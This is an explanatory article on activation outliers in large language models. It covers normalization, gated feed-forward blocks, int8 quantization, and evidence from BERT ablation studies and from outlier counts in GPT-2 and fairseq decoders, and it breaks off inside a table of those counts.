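# Activation outliers and fixed hidden dimensions in large language models

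## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which its layers revise in sequence. Researchers call these numbers activations. They depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Most activations are small, often below 1 in magnitude, but a few, called activation outliers, are tens, hundreds or thousands of times larger.

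A well-known claim is that most outliers fall in a handful of hidden dimensions, which stay the same for every token, layer and text. The best-known version comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which reports about 150,000 outliers per text in only six dimensions of a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Papers such as *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) still repeat the claim as settled background. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also describes a handful of dimensions with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, but there the large values occur at a single token. The word "outlier" is used for both patterns, whether a dimension is large at every token or only at one.

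### The hidden state

The lists for all tokens, stacked as rows, form a table called the hidden state. Each column is one hidden dimension, which the literature also calls an embedding dimension, a channel or a feature. BERT-base, an early and much-studied model, has 768 columns, and LLaMA2-7B has 4,096. In a blog post on the 2022 paper, Dettmers writes a feature as X[:, :, i], meaning all the values in column i, for every token of every text in a batch.

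Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between rows, and the feed-forward block works on each row separately. Neither overwrites the table: each computes a correction, and a residual connection adds the correction to what was there. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

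where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is the correction. Addition has a consequence for any count of outliers. If layer 2 writes 2,000 into some entry, the 2,000 is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds something close to −2,000. Finding the same column large in every layer from 2 to 20 may therefore amount to finding one event nineteen times.

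### Normalization

Numbers that only ever accumulate would make training unstable, so the network also rescales rows as it goes. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the method known as LayerNorm. For a row $x$ with $d$ entries it computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}, \qquad y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i.$$

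The mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ are computed from the row. The gain $g_i$ and the bias $b_i$ are weights, one of each per hidden dimension, and they act on that column at every token. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, split the formula into standardization, which treats all columns alike, and rescaling, which applies a separate gain and bias to each column. A gain far above the others stretches its whole column, and a large bias shifts its whole column by a fixed amount whatever the text, so either can make a column large at every token.

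Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the re-centring did little of the work and dropped it. Their RMSNorm is

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

RMSNorm matched LayerNorm in tests while using less computation. It also has no learned bias, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains, so its gain is the only weight that can scale one column differently from the others.

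Both methods limit how large a normalized entry can be. After RMSNorm's division, the squares in a row average 1, so no entry in a row of 4,096 can exceed √4096 = 64 before the gain is applied. Suppose a row has one entry of 2,000 and the rest are near 0.2. Its RMS is about 31, so the division turns the 2,000 into about 64 and each 0.2 into about 0.006. Without the extreme entry, each 0.2 would become about 1. A fixed threshold, such as the magnitude of 6 that Dettmers and colleagues use, can therefore pick out different entries before and after normalization.

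### Plain and gated feed-forward blocks

A plain feed-forward block multiplies a row by one matrix that widens it, applies a simple function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to the hidden width:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1)\,W_2.$$

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated versions (GLU stands for gated linear unit). These send the row through two matrices side by side, apply a function to one of the results, and multiply the two results entry by entry before the final matrix. The version called SwiGLU is

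$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)\,W_2,$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Following *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), $W$ is the gate projection, $V$ the up projection and $W_2$ the down projection. SwiGLU became the choice of several major model families, PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among them, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

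The entry-by-entry product, which a plain block lacks, matters for outliers because multiplying two moderately large numbers can produce a very large one. In the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B, Raman and colleagues recorded peaks of −36.5 and 13.67 in the two branches and −499 in their product.

### BERT, OPT and LLaMA

BERT, which Google released in 2018, takes in a whole passage at once and learns by filling in masked words. OPT, which Meta AI released in 2022, is a decoder, which predicts each next token from the ones before it. Meta's LLaMA is also a decoder, and *LLaMA* (2023) lists the two changes that concern outliers, which are RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

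| Family | Normalization | Where it acts | Feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LayerNorm (gain and bias) | after each block | plain |
| OPT | LayerNorm (gain and bias) | before each block | plain |
| LLaMA | RMSNorm (gain only) | before each block | gated (SwiGLU) |

Where a model applies normalization affects where a researcher can look for outliers. In BERT it is the last step of a layer, so its gains and biases act directly on the hidden state. In OPT and LLaMA the hidden state passes from layer to layer without being normalized, and only the copy that each block reads is rescaled. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) switched off LayerNorm weights in BERT. When they extended the work to GPT-2, which normalizes before each block like OPT and LLaMA, they had to turn to the output weights of the feed-forward block.

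### How one large value spoils int8

Engineers began counting outliers because of a storage problem. Int8 quantization stores numbers as 8-bit integers, which halves the memory that 16-bit numbers take but leaves only 255 levels, from −127 to 127. The common recipe finds the largest magnitude in a group of numbers and spaces the levels evenly up to it. For 8 bits the step size, as Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, define it, is

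$$\Delta = \frac{\max|X|}{127},$$

and each number then moves to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$.

Dettmers works through a row of ten values, listed here by magnitude: 0.08, −0.10, −0.23, −0.28, −0.29, 0.34, −0.38, −0.53, −2.11 and −67. Without the −67, the largest magnitude is 2.11, the step is about 0.017, and rounding changes each value by less than 0.01. With the −67, the step is 0.53, so −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 all become 0, while −0.38, −0.28, −0.29 and −0.53 all become −0.53. The nine ordinary values end up on four of the 255 levels. The mean error for this row is 0.12, compared with an average of 0.015 for rows without an outlier.

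Giving each row its own step confines the damage to rows that contain an outlier. That helps little if the outliers fill a column, because then every row contains one. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier columns in 16-bit and stored the rest in 8-bit. This method saves less memory as outlier columns become more common. If half the columns held an outlier, half the table would stay in 16-bit.

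### Three statements in one

"Most outliers fall in a few fixed dimensions" joins three statements, and evidence for one need not support the others.

One part of the claim is that few dimensions are involved. Six columns out of 4,096, for example, would be about 0.15% of the table's width. But "involved" could mean that a column crosses the threshold at nearly every token or only once in a thousand tokens.

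Another part of the claim is that the dimensions are fixed, which can mean that the outliers stay in the same dimensions across the tokens of a text, across the layers of a model, across different texts, or across separately trained copies of one design. The last is the most demanding. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the model library Hugging Face, have their outliers in different positions, so the dimensions can be fixed within each trained model but differ between models of the same design.

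The remaining claim is that these dimensions hold most of the outliers. Testing it requires a count of all outliers. Suppose six dimensions are large at every token while thousands of others cross the threshold now and then. Those six might hold 95% of all outliers or 30%. If a study first discards the dimensions with only occasional outliers and then finds that all remaining outliers sit in a few dimensions, it has tested whether persistent dimensions are few, but not what share of all outliers they hold.

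### Channel-wise outliers and massive activations

A channel-wise outlier is a large value that recurs in the same hidden dimension across most tokens. Raman and colleagues found no formal test for one in earlier work, so they proposed a test with two conditions. In a table of activations with one column per hidden dimension, the column's mean must exceed the mean of the whole table by more than $m$ of the table's standard deviations, with $m$ usually 4. The column's own standard deviation must also stay below a small limit, which they set at 1/3. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an unusually clear case in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion rather than next-token prediction. One column stays high at every position, at up to five times the next largest outlier.

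A massive activation is a single entry of the table. Sun and colleagues require its magnitude to exceed 100 and to be at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces a table of roughly 40,000 entries with at most four massive activations, all in columns 1415 and 2533. The largest is around 2,000, against a median near 0.2. Sun and colleagues also searched the model for columns that are large across many tokens and found ten, none of them 1415 or 2533. In LLaMA2-13B they found 25 such columns, and again none contained massive activations. Both kinds of outlier keep to fixed columns in these models, so "the outliers sit in a few fixed dimensions" can be true of either kind, but the dimensions are different.

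Studies still define a massive activation differently. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, take the median over the token's own row instead of the whole table. By that rule, the peak in Qwen2.5-1.5B does not qualify, because it is 7,968 and the median of its row is 13.9, a ratio of about 574. It might qualify with a median over the whole table, where most rows are ordinary. *SignRot* (2026) uses no median and instead tests whether a token's largest channel outweighs all its other channels combined. When it does, rotation, a common way of spreading outliers across columns before quantization, leaves the token's values split into two clusters.

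Massive activations often occur at the first token, which many models expect to be a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Sun and colleagues left the BOS token out by default. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran each model with and without it and found that it makes a considerable difference in the Gemma family.

Names vary as much as thresholds. *DuQuant* (2024) calls channel-wise outliers "normal outliers", while Czakó and colleagues call them "systematic outliers". In the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), "systematic outliers" covers a much wider group, including extreme weights and massive activations. The survey also separates large values in the hidden state from activation spikes, which are extreme values at the input to the feed-forward block's down projection in a few early and late layers. A researcher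 who records only the hidden state will miss the spikes and see only what the down projection writes out.

### The concentration share

The concentration share puts a number on "most". It is the fraction of all above-threshold values that falls in the $k$ most affected hidden dimensions:

$$C_k = \frac{\text{above-threshold values in the top } k \text{ dimensions}}{\text{all above-threshold values}}.$$

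It depends on $k$, on the threshold and on counting as such, as a small table shows. Here are five tokens and six dimensions.

| | Dim 1 | Dim 2 | Dim 3 | Dim 4 | Dim 5 | Dim 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.2 | 40 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 900 | 0.3 |
| Token 2 | −0.4 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 40 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Token 4 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
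| Token 5 | −0.3 | 40 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 6 there are six outliers, five of them in dimension 2, so $C_1$ is 5/6, or 83%. At a threshold of 100 the only outlier is in dimension 5, which then has a 100% share. If outliers are weighted by squared magnitude, dimension 5 has the largest share at any threshold. At a threshold of 6, for example, its entry of 900 contributes 810,000 and the five entries of 40 in dimension 2 contribute 8,000, so dimension 5 has about 99% of the total.

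In int8 quantization with one step size per row, a count tracks how many rows lose precision, and squared magnitude tracks how much the worst row loses. The 900 ruins the precision of token 1's row but doesn't affect the other four. The column of 40s does less damage but affects every row, because it makes the step 0.31, about the size of the ordinary values.

The 900 can also hide the column of 40s. If an ordinary value replaces the 900, the table has a mean of about 7 and a standard deviation of about 15. The column of 40s is then about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so it passes the test of Raman and colleagues at $m = 2$, the loosest setting they tried, but not at $m = 4$. With the 900 included, the mean is about 37 and the standard deviation is about 161, so the column fails even at $m = 2$. Raman and colleagues removed massive activations before looking for outlier channels.

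*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension in real models accounts for about 9% of total variance on average, with a range from 1% to 17% across models, and that the top five account for about 19%. The paper computes these figures after subtracting each column's mean from the hidden states, a step that would turn dimension 2 of the toy table into a column of zeros. A dimension can therefore be large and nearly constant at every token and still have a low share of variance.

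## Evidence from model weights in BERT-family models

Researchers can look for outlier dimensions in BERT without running it on any text, because the LayerNorm that ends each layer applies its gains and biases directly to the hidden state. Kovaleva and colleagues selected a few dimensions from these weights alone and measured how much worse the model performs without them. Their experiments, and several later ones, show that BERT-family models depend heavily on the selected dimensions. None of these studies measured what share of all activation outliers fall in those dimensions.

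### Selecting dimensions by gain and bias

For each layer, Kovaleva and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the final LayerNorm's gains, and did the same for its biases. They counted a dimension as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its gain and its bias were both at least three standard deviations above or below their means.

In BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, dimensions 308 and 381 (numbered from zero) are the two that pass. In layer 11, for example, the gains average 0.817 with a standard deviation of 0.062, and the biases average −0.040 with a standard deviation of 0.068. Dimension 308 has a gain of 1.671 and a bias of −0.667, about 14 and 9 standard deviations from the mean. Dimension 381 has a gain of 0.185 and a bias of 1.234, about 10 and 19 standard deviations from the mean. By the same calculation, 308 stands out in eight of the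 12 layers and 381 in seven.

Each layer has between 4 and 24 gains and between 2 and 9 biases beyond three standard deviations, but few of these outliers are in the same dimension across layers. Requiring a dimension to recur therefore excludes many of them.

An outlying gain can be small as well as large. The gain of dimension 381 is below average in every layer, and in six layers it is the smallest of all 768. Dimension 308 has the largest gain in layers 8 to 11 and a below-average gain in every other layer. A small gain shrinks its column, so any large values there must come from the bias or from the LayerNorm's input. When Kovaleva and colleagues plotted the hidden states for a random passage, dimension 308 was large in most layers, but 381 was visibly large only in layers 7 to 10.

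### Switching the dimensions off

The main experiment is an ablation, which disables part of a model to see what gets worse. Kovaleva and colleagues set the gain and bias of a chosen dimension to zero in the final LayerNorm of every layer, which makes that dimension of the layer's output zero at every token. For one dimension of a 12-layer model, this changes 24 of its more than 100 million weights.

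The researchers hid 15% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages and measured how well each model predicted them. The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, so lower is better. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Loss, full model | Loss, random dimensions off | Loss, worst outlier dimension off | Loss, all outlier dimensions off |
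|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.44 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.87 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

Assuming the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, removing the outlier dimensions lowers the probability that BERT-base typically gives the correct token from about 10% to about 1%. For RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer, the probability falls from about 14% to 0.04%. Removing random dimensions instead never raises the loss by more than 0.04. In one sample passage, RoBERTa without its two outlier dimensions filled the masked positions with nonsense and also garbled unmasked words.

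Disabling the two dimensions also hurts performance on practical tasks. GLUE is a set of language tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each test, which means training it a little further on examples, and then disabled both dimensions. Scores fell by 44.1 points on STS-B, 32.3 on CoLA and 27.9 on MNLI, and by at least 8.6 points on every other test. Disabling random pairs of dimensions lowered scores by at most 1.1 points. The two dimensions affect the tests differently. Disabling 308 alone lowered the STS-B score by 23.4 points but the CoLA score by only 2.2, while disabling 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2.

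Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the test with five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base per task. Removing the two outlier dimensions lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 84.5%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 44.9%. The effect is not in doubt, though its size varies between copies, with standard deviations above 10 points on some tasks.

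When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT-base lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the rest of the network can compensate for the missing dimensions during fine-tuning. The large drops from disabling them after fine-tuning show how much a finished model relies on these dimensions, but don't show that the tasks require them.

#### Is it just the size of the weights?

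Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether disabling other very large weights in BERT-base would do as much harm as disabling outlier dimensions 308 and 381. They disabled the 24 largest gains together with their paired biases, and separately the 24 largest biases together with their paired gains. Each procedure zeroes 48 weights, the same number as disabling the two outlier dimensions. The loss rose from 2.30 to 2.74 for the largest gains and to 3.42 for the largest biases, compared with 4.53 for the outlier dimensions. They concluded that the damage comes from large weights recurring at the same position.

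The comparison is imperfect. Dimension 308 or 381 has the largest bias in eight of the 12 layers, so removal by bias probably disables many of the same weights. Removal by gain selects only large gains, so it misses 381, whose gains are unusually small. When only 24 weights were disabled, disabling dimension 381 did less harm (2.44) than disabling the largest gains (2.72) or the largest biases (3.21). The claim about position holds for the pair and for 308, but not for 381 alone.

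Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the two dimensions in only the first layer or only the last changed little, but the loss rose as they extended the ablation from the last layers back towards the first.

Puccetti and colleagues require an outlier dimension to have unusually large weights across layers and to do at least five times more damage to MNLI accuracy when removed. This definition is stricter and more useful for studying what the model relies on. But it makes it true by definition that removing outlier dimensions is damaging, and it excludes any column of large values that the model barely uses.

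#### Beyond BERT

For models outside the BERF family, Kovaleva and colleagues dropped the gain-and-bias criterion and instead disabled each dimension in turn to see which removals did the most harm. Disabling two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In BART, which they tested on news summarization, the loss rose from 3.1 to 4.4.

The effect in GPT-2 was much weaker. Disabling the most damaging dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, though disabling six at once raised the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, more than 300-fold. Kovaleva and colleagues attributed the difference to size, since their GPT-2 had 770 million weights. The GPT-2 ablation may also be gentler, because it only stops the feed-forward blocks from writing to the column, while the attention blocks still write to it and the residual connection carries its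 existing values forward. In BERT, the ablation clears the whole column at the end of each layer. The gain-and-bias criterion has no direct equivalent in models like GPT-2, and unusual gains can't be used to identify outliers where the LayerNorm gains are constant across dimensions, as in OPT.

### How fixed the positions are

The criterion guarantees some stability within one trained model, because a dimension must recur across layers to meet it, but no single version worked for all six BERT-family models. Kovaleva and colleagues lowered the requirement from half of the layers to a third for BERT-large, and lowered the cutoff from three standard deviations to two for RoBERTa. The RoBERTa change is large. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 2 of 768 would lie beyond three standard deviations by chance, and about 35 would lie beyond two.

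Hidden states give an independent check. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) ran 10,000 sentences from each of two datasets through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. They found the largest and smallest entries of each token vector, with more than 3.5 million vectors per model. In RoBERTa, the largest entry is in dimension 588 for every vector, and the smallest is in dimension 77 for 88% of them. These are the same two dimensions whose ablation damages the model. In BERT-base, the smallest entry is in dimension 557 for 96.6% of vectors.

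BERT-large fits this pattern less well. Luo and colleagues found that its most extreme dimension changes with depth: 896 in layers 1 to 10, 678 in layers 10 to 17, 122 in layers 16 to 19, 928 in layers 19 to 23, and none in the last layer. A rule that requires a dimension to be extreme in half of the layers can easily miss such dimensions, which may be why the rule had to be relaxed for this model.

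Across separately trained models the positions are not fixed at all.

| Design | Trained copy | Outlier dimensions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | public release (uncased) | 308, 381 | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-base | public release | 557 | Luo and colleagues |
| BERT-base | MultiBERTs, seed 1 | 218, 674 | Puccetti and colleagues |
| BERT-medium | public release | 400, 427 | Kovaleva and colleagues |
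| BERT-medium | retrained on BookCorpus | 417 | Kovaleva and colleagues |
| BERT-medium | retrained, separator after each sentence | 281, 378 | Puccetti and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | public release | 77, 588 | Luo and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | retrained on Wikipedia | 81 | Luo and colleagues |

The first two rows may reflect different releases of BERT-base, since the positions differ between the Google and Hugging Face copies. MultiBERTs is a set of BERT-base models that Google researchers trained from different random starting weights.

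The number of outlier dimensions varies too. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium from scratch and saved it every 2,000 steps. After about 50,000 steps, some gains and biases began to drift from the rest, around the time the loss began to fall. By the end, only dimension 417 had both a gain and a bias more than three standard deviations from the mean, whereas the published BERT-medium has two outlier dimensions.

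Luo and colleagues report that different starting weights led to different outlier dimensions in their own models. Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of BERT-medium from identical starting weights on differently prepared text, and the copies did not all end up with the same outlier dimensions, so starting weights are not the whole explanation. Anyone who wants to treat outlier columns separately, for example in int8 quantization, therefore has to find them again for every trained model.

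#### After fine-tuning

People usually fine-tune BERT-family models before using them, so it matters whether the outlier dimensions persist. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned each of eight models on five GLUE tasks, with four random seeds per task. They represented each text by one vector and called a dimension an outlier if its variance across texts was at least five times the average variance over all dimensions.

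Most of the original outlier dimensions still qualify under this definition. GPT-2 kept the same top three, and both GPT-2 and RoBERTa have dimensions that qualified in all 20 runs. BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, share their four most frequent outlier dimensions. Outlier dimensions are less stable in the Pythia decoders. In the two smallest, no dimension qualified in more than 70% of the runs.

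However, fine-tuning adds many other dimensions to the original ones in BERT and RoBERTa. The number of dimensions that qualified in at least one run rises from 2 before fine-tuning to 62 after it for BERT, from 4 to 64 for RoBERTa, and only from 6 to 8 for GPT-2. These totals pool 20 runs, so any single fine-tuned BERT has fewer than 62. Still, "a handful" describes the BERT that Google released better than the range of models fine-tuned from it.

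Defining outliers by variance also excludes channel-wise outliers that are nearly constant, and can include dimensions that are centred on zero but vary widely from text to text. The persistence that Rudman and colleagues found may therefore not hold for the dimensions that the gain-and-bias criterion selects.

### Word position and word frequency

Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to positional embeddings. BERT and RoBERTa learn one vector for each position in a text and add it to the token's vector at the input to encode word order. In BERT-base, the vector for the first position has its smallest entry in dimension 557. In RoBERTa, 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onwards have their largest entry in dimension 588. Luo and colleagues propose that LayerNorm then spreads the pattern, because it applies the same gains and biases to every token, and that the residual connections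 carry it to later layers.

They supported this with two experiments. In one, they trained a simple classifier to predict a token's position from its vector and scored each dimension by the size of its value times the classifier's weight for it. The outlier dimensions scored highest, but because the score includes the value itself, a dimension with extreme values tends to score high whatever it encodes. In the other, they trained RoBERTa-base with and without positional embeddings. Only the model with them developed an outlier, in dimension 81. However, the model without them had a perplexity of 354.0, against 4.3 for the other. Since outliers emerge as a model starts to learn, their absence from a model that learned so little is weak evidence about their cause.

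Puccetti and colleagues linked the outlier dimensions to word frequency instead. In each layer of BERT-base, they compared tokens' values in dimensions 308 and 381 with how common those tokens are in text like BERT's training data. Both dimensions correlate with frequency far more strongly than random ones do, with a peak correlation of about 0.5. The correlation for 381 is highest in the middle layers, where removing it also does the most harm. The correlation for 308 is highest in the early layers, but removing it does more harm towards the late layers. Without the two dimensions, BERT-base predicts common tokens more often and rare ones less often. It also loses a typical attention pattern in which most tokens attend to the same few tokens, such as the separator that marks the end of a sentence.

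To test whether token frequency causes the outlier effect, Puccetti and colleagues varied the training data of three BERT-medium models. The first saw a separator after every sentence, and the second saw one only every 256 tokens, about a tenth as many. For the third, they replaced many common tokens with random rare ones. Removing the worst outlier dimension lowered MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9% in the first model, from 79.2% to 47.4% in the second, and from 76.8% to 74.4% in the third. The loss was larger with fewer separators, so separators alone cannot explain it. Flattening the token frequencies in the third model nearly removed the effect, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also made the text partly nonsensical and the model worse. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may simply have less accuracy to lose.

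They regard both explanations as possible, because the two outlier dimensions in each model behave differently. Later training experiments look to the optimizer instead.

### Importance and the share of outliers

These results all concern which dimensions a model relies on. They support two parts of the well-known claim, that the dimensions are few and that they recur within a trained model. For three reasons, they do not imply the third part, that these dimensions hold most of the activation outliers.

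An outlying weight need not produce an outlying activation, as layer 11 of BERT-base shows. LayerNorm turns a standardized entry $z$ into $g z + b$, where $g$ is the dimension's gain and $b$ is its bias. For the output to reach a magnitude of 6, the threshold that Dettmers and colleagues use, a typical dimension needs $z$ of about 7.3 in either direction. Dimension 308, which has a large gain and a negative bias, reaches the threshold at $z$ of about −3.2. Dimension 381 has a gain of only 0.185 and needs $z$ of about 25.8. No standardized value in a row of 768 entries can exceed $\sqrt{767}$, or about 27.7, and a value reaches that maximum only when all the other entries are equal. Dimension 381 can therefore hardly ever cross the threshold, although its weights are among the most extreme in the layer.

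The damage from ablating a dimension does not track the size of its activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared the two in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They first measured how much each dimension contributes to cosine similarity, a common score for how alike two vectors are. Large entries dominate this score. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributes at least 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, that dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. They then set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. The dimensions that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions in any of the four models, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

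The same columns can look essential or dispensable depending on where researchers remove them. Luo and colleagues ran the model as normal, zeroed the outlier columns in its output vectors, and trained a simple classifier on the result. Accuracy on film-review sentiment went from 85.9% to 85.4% for BERT and from 88.4% to 88.7% for RoBERTa, so the classifier did not need the columns. However, the network's later layers perform badly when the columns are zeroed in an earlier layer. Part of that harm may come through the other columns, because removing a very large entry lowers the standard deviation of its row, and the next LayerNorm then scales up every remaining entry.

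A single dimension can also be useful even if the model can do without it. Rudman and colleagues classified texts using only a cutoff on the dimension with the highest variance. This lowered average accuracy over the five tasks only from 81.9% to 79.7% for GPT-2, but from 88.2% to 71.2% for RoBERTa. They warn against generalizing from BERT and RoBERTa to other models, as earlier work on outlier dimensions often did.

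The last reason is that the share of outliers found in the fixed dimensions also depends on how many occur in all the other dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues report that up to 95% of tokens have abnormally large values at the dimensions they identified. At 95%, the two such dimensions in BERT-base would account for 20% of all outliers if each of the other 766 dimensions crossed the threshold at one token in 100, and 96% if each did so at one token in 10,000.

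Two studies of BERT come closer to the missing measurement because they examined activations directly. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) investigated why BERT-base loses accuracy when its activations are quantized to 8 bits. Quantizing all activations cut accuracy on MNLI from 84.9% to 42.7%. Exempting only the sums that the residual connection forms after each feed-forward block brought it back to 82.6%. They then plotted the output of the feed-forward stage for ten texts and marked every value more than six standard deviations from the mean. The marked values line up in a few columns, each a hidden dimension, and the pattern recurs in every layer and every GLUE task they examined. This is good visual evidence that the outliers occur in a few dimensions that stay the same across texts, but the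 paper gives no count of the marked values outside those columns.

Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, fine-tuned BERT-base on one GLUE task and measured the share of activation energy, the sum of squared activations, in the top 1% of dimensions (about eight of 768). The share was 15% at the input and 55% at layer 11. These figures come from 64 texts and a single training run. Because they weight activations by squared magnitude, a count of outliers in the same model could give a much higher or lower share.

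## Evidence from counting outliers in GPT-2, GPT-J and fairseq models

The BERT studies started from a model's weights or from the damage caused by removing a dimension, whereas Dettmers and colleagues started from activations. They ran ten decoders on text and counted the hidden dimensions that repeatedly hold large values. The best-known figures, 150,000 outliers in six dimensions, come from their work. The counts are good evidence that large values recur in a few dimensions of these models, but weak evidence about the share of all outliers in those dimensions, because the counting rule excludes outliers in other dimensions.

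### The ten models

The ten models are four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI, and five decoders that Meta AI trained with fairseq, its software library for sequence models. Dettmers and colleagues chose models from three training codebases so that a bug in one codebase could not explain the results. For the same reason, they ran the analysis in two software packages.

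The figures people quote come from the fairseq models. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) describes their design. The models normalize before each block and have a plain feed-forward block with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The 6.7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and 4,096 hidden dimensions, and the 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and 5,120.

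The outlier counts come from GPT-2, GPT-J and fairseq models, which resemble OPT but are separate models. The six outlier dimensions therefore belong to fairseq's 6.7-billion-parameter model, not to OPT-6.7B, which has the same nominal size. Dettmers and colleagues used OPT to test accuracy, converting models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters to int8 and comparing their scores on four language tests with the 16-bit scores. Heatmaps of OPT's own activations come from later work.

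### The 6, 25% and 6% thresholds

Dettmers and colleagues count a hidden dimension as an outlier dimension if it has values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. In each layer, they checked the key, query and value projections, the attention output projection, and the first feed-forward matrix. They skipped the second feed-forward matrix because they had found no such outliers there. That matrix is the counterpart of a gated block's down projection, so their count would miss any activation spikes.

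The magnitude threshold of 6 comes from quantization. When Dettmers and colleagues kept every column containing a value of magnitude 6 or more in 16-bit, converting the rest to int8 no longer raised perplexity. The threshold therefore marks roughly where large values start to make int8 conversion harmful. It is not a statistical cutoff, although it lies well outside the usual range of ordinary dimensions, −3.5 to 3.5. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* still recommends 6 as the default for int8 conversion and suggests a lower value for less stable models, such as small or fine-tuned ones.

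Dettmers and colleagues used the smallest model to set the other two thresholds. They chose the layer threshold so that exactly one dimension would pass, and chose the token threshold the same way. The next most common outlier appeared in a single layer, which they give as 2% of layers, although one layer out of 12 is 8%. The 2% figure would make sense if they counted each projection as a layer.

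The count of one outlier dimension in the smallest GPT-2 was therefore set by the experiment's design and is not a result. That model's row in the table below is exactly at both thresholds, 25% of layers and 6% of tokens. The layer threshold probably matters little for large models, where Dettmers and colleagues found that an outlier dimension appears either in most layers or in none. They report no similar finding for the token threshold.

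### The counts

The models appear in order of perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The last column gives the median value of the most common outlier dimension in each model.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
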